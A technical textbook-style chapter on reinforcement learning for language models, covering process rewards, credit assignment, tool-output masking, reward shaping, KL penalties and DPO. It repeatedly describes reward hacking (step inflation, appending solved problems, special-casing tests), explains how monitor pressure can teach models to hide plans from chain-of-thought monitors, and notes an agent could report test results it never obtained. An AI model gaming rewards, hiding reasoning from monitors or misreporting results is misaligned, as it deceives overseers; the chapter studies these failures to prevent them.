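The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. The right solution then totals −0.10 and the wrong one −2.62, so the right one scores higher. But every step now lowers the total, and adding a useful check graded 0.95 lowers it by another 0.05. A model can therefore raise its total by padding when step rewards are positive, and by skipping work when they are negative.

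Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed both failures. They trained a 7B model on mathematics with GRPO and a PRM that explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. They compared four ways of using it, and three kinds of hack appeared:

- *Step inflation.* One reward gave 60% weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. A solution with one bad step in four gets 0.30 from the second part, but splitting the good steps until the bad one is one in twenty raises this to 0.38. The model learned to split simple operations into many steps, and this reward had the lowest test accuracy of the four.
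- *Step reduction.* Another reward divided each step's grade by the number of steps. The model put its entire solution into a single step to collect the full grade at once.
- *Solution appending.* Without strict format rules, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that one, so the reward was perfect while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

The best results came from using the step grades only to remove credit, so that correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones received no update. This variant averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for using the verdict alone and 38% for checking the final answer against the known one. It still needed a penalty on the number of steps to keep that number from inflating. Using the verdict alone, with the same credit for every step, also did better than checking the final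 answer, so much of the benefit came from having a grader examine the steps, even without step-level credit.

*Implicit rewards* need no separate grader. If a policy is optimal for a reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the advantage of each token under that objective is

$$A^*(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5 has an advantage of $0.1 \times \ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.09$. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the scaled log-ratio also gives the advantage for agents whose tools respond unpredictably, although it then no longer recovers the reward itself. They used it to choose among finished runs and to locate errors, and it outperformed dedicated reward models while needing no extra training.

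The formula is approximate in practice because a real policy is never exactly optimal. Oh and colleagues extend it to algorithms without a KL penalty by arguing that clipping keeps the policy close to the reference. This argument is weak because PPO clips relative to the old policy, which changes during training, so the policy can still drift far from the reference. The score, like a critic's value, reflects the reward used in training, so it can't serve as an independent check for reward hacking.

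### Comparing turns from the same state

For agents, a turn is often a more natural unit of credit than a token. A program can check the results of some turns, such as whether a database query ran, so a designer can reward those turns directly. *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents in conversations with users, compares giving every turn the same reward with giving each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The two schemes are identical when the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, so distinguishing the contributions of different turns requires more information.

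Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, gets this information from states that several runs pass through. It collects every action taken from the same state, such as the same web page, and compares the discounted returns that followed. Action $a_t$ in run $i$ gets the total advantage

$$A = \underbrace{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}_{\text{whole run}} + \omega\,\underbrace{\big(G_t - \mathrm{mean}(G \text{ from the same state})\big)}_{\text{this action}}$$

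where $R_i$ is the run's total reward, $G_t$ is the discounted return from that action, and $\omega$ is usually 1. A variant divides both parts by their standard deviations.

Two shopping runs reach the same page of search results. In run 1, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it, earning a reward of 1. In run 2, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product, earning 0. With a discount of 0.95, the returns from the three clicks on the results page are $0.95^3 = 0.86$ for the wrong item, $0.95$ for the right item and $0$ for "next page", with a mean of 0.60.

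| Click on the results page | Whole-run part | Same-state part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, wrong item | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Run 1, right item | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Run 2, next page | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

The order is correct, but clicking the wrong item still gets a large positive advantage because the agent recovered from the mistake. Only the discount separates the two clicks, so at $\gamma = 1$ they would get the same credit until other runs clicked the wrong item and failed. The comparison also treats the two visits as the same state, even though the agent already knew on the second visit that one item was wrong. The baseline for the first click includes the return from the second visit, which the first click influenced, so the estimate is slightly biased.

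The results were still good. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds, with eight runs per group.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's grouping of repeated states added about half a second to iterations of about six minutes. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld occurred more than once, partly because untrained agents move in loops. If no state repeats, the same-state part is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

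Agents that work at a command line rarely see the same state twice, because nearly every screen of output is unique. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on command-line tasks, and GiGPO scored below GSPO in seven of nine comparisons. On a harder set of tasks, GiGPO scored slightly above GSPO. Their own method groups runs by the structure of their commands. On tasks that combine a written answer with file edits, it scored 21.9%, compared with 10.9% when they kept only the whole-run advantage. It is hard to judge how much of this gain comes from better credit assignment, because scores rise and fall unpredictably with the maximum length of the command sequences compared. On tasks with text answers, limits of one to five commands gave 34.7%, 29.8%, 44.5%, 41.1% and 36.2%, respectively.

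### Masking tool outputs

An agent's transcript mixes text that the policy wrote with text that tools returned. The policy gradient contains terms only for the policy's own tokens, so the training code multiplies each token's loss by a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens from the policy and 0 for tokens from a tool:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

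Masked tokens still serve as context for all later tokens. Oh and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory by treating tool outputs as transitions. Su and Wen average only over the tokens of the agent's responses.

Without the mask, the loss treats tool outputs as if the policy had chosen them. The score function averages to zero only over the policy's own samples, so these extra terms don't cancel. Successful runs tend to contain messages such as "all tests passed", and failed runs tend to contain error messages, so training would make the model more likely to write the first kind and less likely to write the second. The software normally inserts the real tool output, but because the same weights generate the rest of the agent's text, the change can also affect what it writes elsewhere, such as in its final summary. The agent might then report test results it never obtained,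 which would look deceptive even though the cause was a bug in the loss code.

The effect can be large because tool outputs are often longer than the agent's own text. Many of their tokens are also improbable under the policy, and lowering their probability further can make training unstable. The mask must also apply to the token count, the KL penalty and the entropy. If a tool returns a 10,000-token file, dividing the loss by the total number of tokens reduces the weight of a 500-token response by more than 95%.

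### Intermediate rewards that keep the best policy

Rewards for progress can change what the agent should do. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs or delayed endings, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which runs score best. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how good each state is, and adds to each step the reward

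$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even if the guess is poor. This is because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the discounted extra rewards from step $t$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the potential is the share of tests that pass and there is no discount. An agent moves from 0 to 0.5, breaks something and drops to 0.25, then reaches 1 and stops. The extra rewards are +0.5, −0.25, +0.75 and −1, which sum to zero. The final −1 is there because finished runs are assigned a potential of zero. Without it, the agent would keep a bonus equal to the final share of passing tests, which would be a new outcome reward. If drops in the potential were not penalized, the agent could earn a bonus repeatedly by breaking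 and fixing the same test.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives three conditions for potentials that depend on an agent's history: the potential must be bounded, it must be zero at the end, and the shaping must use the same discount as the return. If the return has no discount but the shaping uses 0.99, an agent that spends 100 steps at a potential of 1 loses a total of 1, so the shaping acts as a length penalty.

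Sources differ on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. The cancellation works within any rollout that uses one fixed potential, so updating the potential between batches doesn't break it. The rewards still shift from batch to batch, which makes a critic harder to train.

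In an algorithm that uses full returns, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from the return at each step, so it acts as a baseline. Under GRPO with one total reward per run, it has no effect, because every run in a group starts from the same prompt and gets the same $-\Phi(s_0)$. Normalizing or clipping the step rewards stops the shaping terms from cancelling. The guarantee concerns the proxy reward, so if special-casing the tests is the best policy before shaping, it remains so afterwards.

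### How outcome rewards shape written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this *chain of thought* for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI showed in 2025 that training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can teach a model to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. One proposed safeguard is to let the monitor see only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that the reasoning can still become misleading, for two reasons. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize this to its reasoning. Also, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning can make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

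A small calculation shows the second effect. Suppose the reasoning states a plan to special-case the tests in half of the runs and doesn't mention one in the other half. The monitor, which reads only the outputs, flags 50% of them in the first group and 10% in the second. If an unflagged output gets a reward of 1 and a flagged one gets 0, the average reward is 0.7, so stating the plan has an advantage of −0.2 and leaving it out has +0.2. These advantages are accurate, and a perfect critic would assign them too, so better credit assignment wouldn't remove the pressure to leave the plan out.

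The summary *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that in two of three settings, the paper's two mitigations made the reasoning easier to monitor, with equal or better task performance. The evidence that training on outputs can obfuscate reasoning began with a research note by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. In a comment on the note, the safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the hack was easy enough to need little or no reasoning, and that with a single task the model could learn very specific tricks. If a model needs to reason to carry out a hack, it may be harder for it to keep the plan out of its reasoning.

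Outcome rewards also give no direct credit for readable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all trained with outcome rewards, often mix nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning and then give a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible, but the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

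A final-answer check also can't distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess that the model then verified. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) hypothesizes, without testing it, that this is why models take such shortcuts on science problems, and proposes penalizing the process as well. But penalizing the written process gives models the same incentive to hide shortcuts that OpenAI found with monitors.

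Another option is to give reasoning tokens no credit. That would remove the direct pressure on them, though reasoning could still change because it shares parameters with the output. It may also hurt training. When He and colleagues set the weight of reasoning tokens to zero in WebShop, training eventually collapsed, while a weight of 0.3 worked best.

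## The KL penalty and the exact policy it aims for

When a policy is trained only to maximize reward, nothing in the objective preserves the starting model's other behavior. In the three-answer example, the best such policy always special-cases the tests. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse onto one answer doesn't require a flawed reward or poor exploration. Whenever one answer scores highest, the best policy gives it every time, even if users would prefer some variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty can oppose that pressure but not remove it. Adding the penalty changes the best policy to one with an exact formula.

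### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$, the KL-regularized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

To solve it, define a target distribution that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

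Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as matching $\pi^*$.

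The target policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a paper reports $\beta = 0.04$ without the scale of its rewards, readers can't tell how strong the penalty was. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target, because the change in $Z$ cancels it.

The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with $\beta$ as a temperature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces its use in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In 2010 Ziebart derived it for RL with an entropy bonus, which is the special case where the reference policy is uniform. Language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

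### The three answers under different penalties

At $\beta = 0.5$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 7.4 for the correct fix, 1 for the broken fix and 20.1 for special-casing. Multiplying each by its reference probability gives 1.48, 0.79 and 0.20, which sum to $Z = 2.47$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the second row of the table.

| $\beta$ | Correct fix | Broken fix | Special-casing | Expected proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
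|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 3.88 |

The true reward, which is the share of correct fixes, peaks at 0.71 near $\beta = 0.30$. When the penalty is stronger, the target policy still produces many broken fixes. As the penalty weakens past the peak, special-casing becomes more common and overtakes the correct fix at $\beta = 0.17$. The expected proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

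The best $\beta$ also depends on how wrong the reward is. If special-casing earned 1.1 instead of 1.5, the true reward would peak at 0.91, near $\beta = 0.16$. A value that worked well with one reward model may therefore work poorly with another.

Policies at the same KL divergence from the reference can have different true rewards. At $\beta = 0.25$, the target is 1.6 nats from the reference and has a true reward of 0.69. At update 230, the earlier run without a penalty was about as far from the reference but had a true reward of 0.995. The target has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance, 1.08 compared with 1.00 for that run, and the extra proxy reward comes from special-casing. A run that stops early can therefore have a higher true reward than the exact solution of the objective.

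### What the penalty protects

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference policy. If special-casing earned 1, the same as the correct fix, the correct fix would stay 20 times as likely at every $\beta$, and the true reward would approach 0.95 as the penalty shrank. But special-casing earns 0.5 more, which multiplies its probability relative to the correct fix by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$.

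If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, so does the target policy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make the same point about clusters of behaviour: reweighting a frozen reference can only keep or rescale the clusters it already contains. Language models rarely give any text zero probability, though, so in practice the target gives a rare hack a low probability until $\beta$ gets small. If the reference probability of special-casing is $p$, special-casing becomes more likely than the correct fix under the target when $\beta$ falls below $0.5/\ln(0.20/p)$. This threshold is 0.17 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.026 for $p = 10^{-9}$.

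The penalty limits special-casing only because the reference policy rarely does it, not because its reward is wrong. If the reference probabilities of the correct fix and special-casing were swapped, the target policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would special-case the tests 82% of the time and fix the bug 1.5% of the time. So if researchers fine-tune a model on transcripts of hacks and then use it as the reference policy for RL, the penalty makes the hack harder to unlearn.

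The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for a pass/fail reward. For a target that passes 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and about 0.46 if it passes half the time. If the reference already passes 90% of the time, $\beta$ would have to be infinite. Comparing two base models at the same $\beta$ therefore changes the target pass rate as well as the model. Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate first and calculating $\beta$ from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference passes.

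### Why training only approaches the target

Computing $Z$ exactly would require the reward of every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ answers of 1,000 tokens. Sampling from the reference policy gives an estimate of $Z$, but rare answers with high rewards can make up most of the sum. Special-casing accounts for 1% of the samples but, at $\beta = 0.1$, 88% of $Z$. A batch of 100 samples contains no special-casing 37% of the time, and the estimate is then about an eighth of the true value.

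Generating from the target one token at a time is just as hard, because the right probability for the next token depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over everything that could follow it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that low-compute token-level substitutes fail when the reward is the answer's own log-probability under the reference. With this reward and $\beta = 1$, the target probability of each answer is proportional to the square of its reference probability. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and the first has one possible continuation while the second has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling gives the first token a probability of $0.25/(0.25 + 10 \times 0.05^2) = 0.91$, but squaring and rescaling the probabilities at each token leaves it at 0.5.

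Policy gradients avoid both calculations because they need only samples from the current policy and its log-ratio to the reference. But they aren't guaranteed to reach the target. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the losses in PPO and GRPO only approximate the KL-regularized objective. Even with the exact objective, the network may be unable to represent the target, or training may get stuck before reaching it.

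Dymetman illustrates both problems with a toy model small enough for exact calculation. Answers consist of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it can't represent the target. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three answers that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. Filtering the reference would have kept all nine passing answers. Other policies with the same restriction came much closer to that filtered distribution, but their answers passed less often. A policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the target, also collapsed at small $\beta$ when training started from the reference. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

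*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the divergence that the penalty measures, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ fell much more slowly. The second divergence is large when the policy has stopped giving answers that the reference gives, but such losses add little to the first. For example, if a policy completely drops a type of answer that has probability 0.20 under the reference, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers, the first divergence is only $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$ nats. A low KL in the training log is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept the variety of its answers.

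### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the target policy as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the target is the posterior. In the three-answer example, the prior odds of special-casing against the correct fix are 1 to 20. The reward multiplies these odds by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$, giving about 1 to 7, and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$, giving about 7 to 1. Using a small $\beta$ means treating the reward as very strong evidence, which is unwise if the reward has errors.

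To derive this, shift the rewards so that none is positive, and suppose that an answer counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. The distribution of answers given that they are optimal is then $\pi^*$, and the overall probability of an optimal answer is $Z$. Dividing the earlier expression for the objective by $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \le \log Z$$

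Training therefore raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Statisticians call this *variational inference* and use it when they can't compute a posterior directly.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. This separation gives researchers a useful test for reward hacking. They can draw many answers from the reference policy, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and measure the weighted share of hacks. If that share is large, the target itself puts much of its probability on hacks, and a better optimizer won't help. If it is small but the trained model hacks often, either training has strayed from the target or the hack is too rare to appear in the sample.

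Korbak and colleagues make the stronger claim that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that RL degenerates without the KL term, while methods that match a target distribution without RL work well. Later practice has weakened the claim about degeneration, since DAPO and other recipes train useful reasoning models with no KL penalty, though often with some loss of diversity. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that one may want only the single best answer in tasks such as translation, and that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing $\beta$.

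They note that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments at Anthropic. The exact targets in the table come close to this pattern. In every row, the gain in expected proxy reward over the reference is 0.62 to 0.70 times the square root of the KL.

### From the target to DPO

DPO runs the formula backwards. Instead of finding the best policy for a given reward, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ask which reward would make a given policy $\pi_\theta$ the best one. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is the implicit reward from the discussion of credit assignment, now for a whole answer instead of a single token:

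$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For the target at $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards are 0.55 for the correct fix, −0.45 for the broken fix and 1.05 for special-casing. These are the original rewards minus $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.45.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. Putting the implicit reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

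$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO training requires no sampling, only the log-probabilities of the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ under both models. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$, where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are their implicit rewards. The weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher. In tests on summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO.

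DPO is still subject to the reward's errors, even though it has no separate reward model. Suppose judges prefer special-casing the tests to the correct fix 62% of the time, and the other comparisons also match the proxy rewards. A perfect DPO fit at $\beta = 0.1$ then special-cases the tests 88% of the time, the same rate as in RLHF.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite reward gaps. Preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair, so every recorded comparison is unanimous. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. In DPO, $\beta$ therefore doesn't limit how far the policy can move, and the distance it moves depends heavily on the number of training steps and the learning rate. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and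 colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that implicit rewards tend toward infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

A second assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when it can't, even with unlimited clean data. In the paper's example, answers 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the probability of answer 1 without lowering that of answer 2.

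If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit reward gap between those two is correct. At $\beta = 5$ this means $\theta = 0.2$, which lowers the probability of the best answer from 0.33 to 0.27 and the expected reward from 2.00 to 1.94. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead. Whether DPO raises or lowers the expected reward can therefore depend on which pairs people compare.

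### Where trained DPO models depart from the target

The DPO loss depends on how much the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has changed from the reference model, so the model can remain more likely to write the rejected answer. Even the exact target policy can favour the rejected answer. At $\beta = 1$, the correct fix has a probability of 0.39 and the broken fix 0.57. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimal policy favours the preferred answer. That conclusion is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the exact RLHF solution has the same odds. Their examples show that neither method guarantees that the model will usually give the preferred answer.

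The accuracy figure in DPO training logs is easy to misread for the same reason. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that it measures how often the preferred answer's probability, relative to the rejected answer's, is higher under the policy than under the reference. A model can therefore score 100% and still write the rejected answer most of the time.

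Both answers can also become less likely together, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss constrains only the margin between the two answers, not where the remaining probability goes. Suppose the data compare only the correct fix with the broken fix. A policy that gives probability 0.495 to each fix and 0.01 to special-casing the tests has a loss of 0.41 at $\beta = 0.5$. A policy that gives 0.10 to each fix and 0.80 to special-casing has the same loss, although it special-cases the tests 80 times as often. The losses would differ if the data also included comparisons with special-casing.

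*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers on DPO lowering the probability of preferred answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives the simplest demonstration. It trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, and the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never", the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers also fell on test data. Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, and reading samples from the trained model, would reveal a shift that the loss and accuracy do not show.

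## Computing the KL penalty

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it exactly. Training code estimates it from the answers it has already sampled, using the two models' log-probabilities for each token. There are several estimators, and the estimate can go into the reward or the loss. Some combinations of estimator and placement apply the penalty in the KL-regularized objective, others apply a different penalty, and one applies no penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$.

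### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

The names come from a blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. For a sampled token, let $w$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

Suppose the policy gives the sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.25. Then $w = 0.5$, $k_1 = 0.69$, $k_2 = 0.24$ and $k_3 = 0.19$. To compare these estimates with the true divergence, suppose the vocabulary has only one other token, which has a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference policy.

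| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.250 |
| Exact KL | – | – | 0.144 | 0.275 |

The estimator k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is correct, but single values can be negative. The term $w - 1$ in k3 averages to zero over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative and is usually less noisy. But it can be very large when the policy samples a token that it gives a much lower probability than the reference policy does. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, k3 is 493 and k1 is −6.2. The average of k2 is slightly wrong, but it is close to the true KL when the two models are similar.

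### Why a correct value can have a wrong gradient

The last column of the table shows the gradient for the first token's logit when code differentiates each estimate. It doesn't match the values, because changing the weights affects the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms. The first comes from the change in the estimate for a given token, and the second comes from the change in how often the policy samples each token. Backpropagating through an estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the second.

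The reference probability doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi$, the score function, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore has no effect on average, and a larger $\beta$ only adds noise. The whole gradient is in the second term, so k1 works correctly in the reward. Differentiating k2 gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla \log \pi$, which has the correct average even though the value of k2 is biased.

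For k3, the gradient is $(1-w)\,\nabla \log \pi$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that its average is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with its arguments swapped. Most papers call this the forward KL and the intended penalty the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos use the opposite names.

Both divergences pull the policy toward the reference, but they restrain a rare hack differently. The intended gradient pushes an answer down in proportion to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which keeps growing as the answer becomes more likely. With k3 in the loss, the corresponding factor is $1-w$, which never exceeds 1. The table treats each answer in the three-answer example as a single token and uses Tang and Munos's exact solution for the swapped penalty.

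| $\beta$ | Penalty | Correct fix | Broken fix | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended KL | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1 | k3 in the loss | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | Intended KL | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | k3 in the loss | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Even at the best $\beta$, the true reward with k3 in the loss reaches only 0.36, compared with 0.71 for the intended penalty. These figures don't carry over to a language model, because its answers have many tokens and k3 acts on each one separately. But the limit on how hard k3 can push against each token still applies.

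### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Classic RLHF with PPO subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Each token's return then includes the KL cost of everything that follows it:

$$-\beta \sum_{s \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(a_s \mid s_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_s \mid s_s)}$$

With a KL penalty in the loss, as in GRPO, each token is penalized only for its own divergence. A penalty in the reward also discourages tokens that lead to divergence later, such as an opening phrase that is equally likely under both models but leads the policy into text that the reference policy would almost never write. With the penalty in the reward, PPO's value function predicts returns after the KL deduction, as Lambert notes, so its output reflects both the grader's score and the penalty.

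Tang and Munos measured how much these differences matter. They trained an 8B Llama 3 model on mathematics at $\beta = 0.001$, and putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL as using the correct per-token gradient. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences nearly agree. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimizing only the KL, which was large at the start. Putting k3 in the loss made little progress on this task, the correct per-token gradient did better, and gradients that included later tokens did best.

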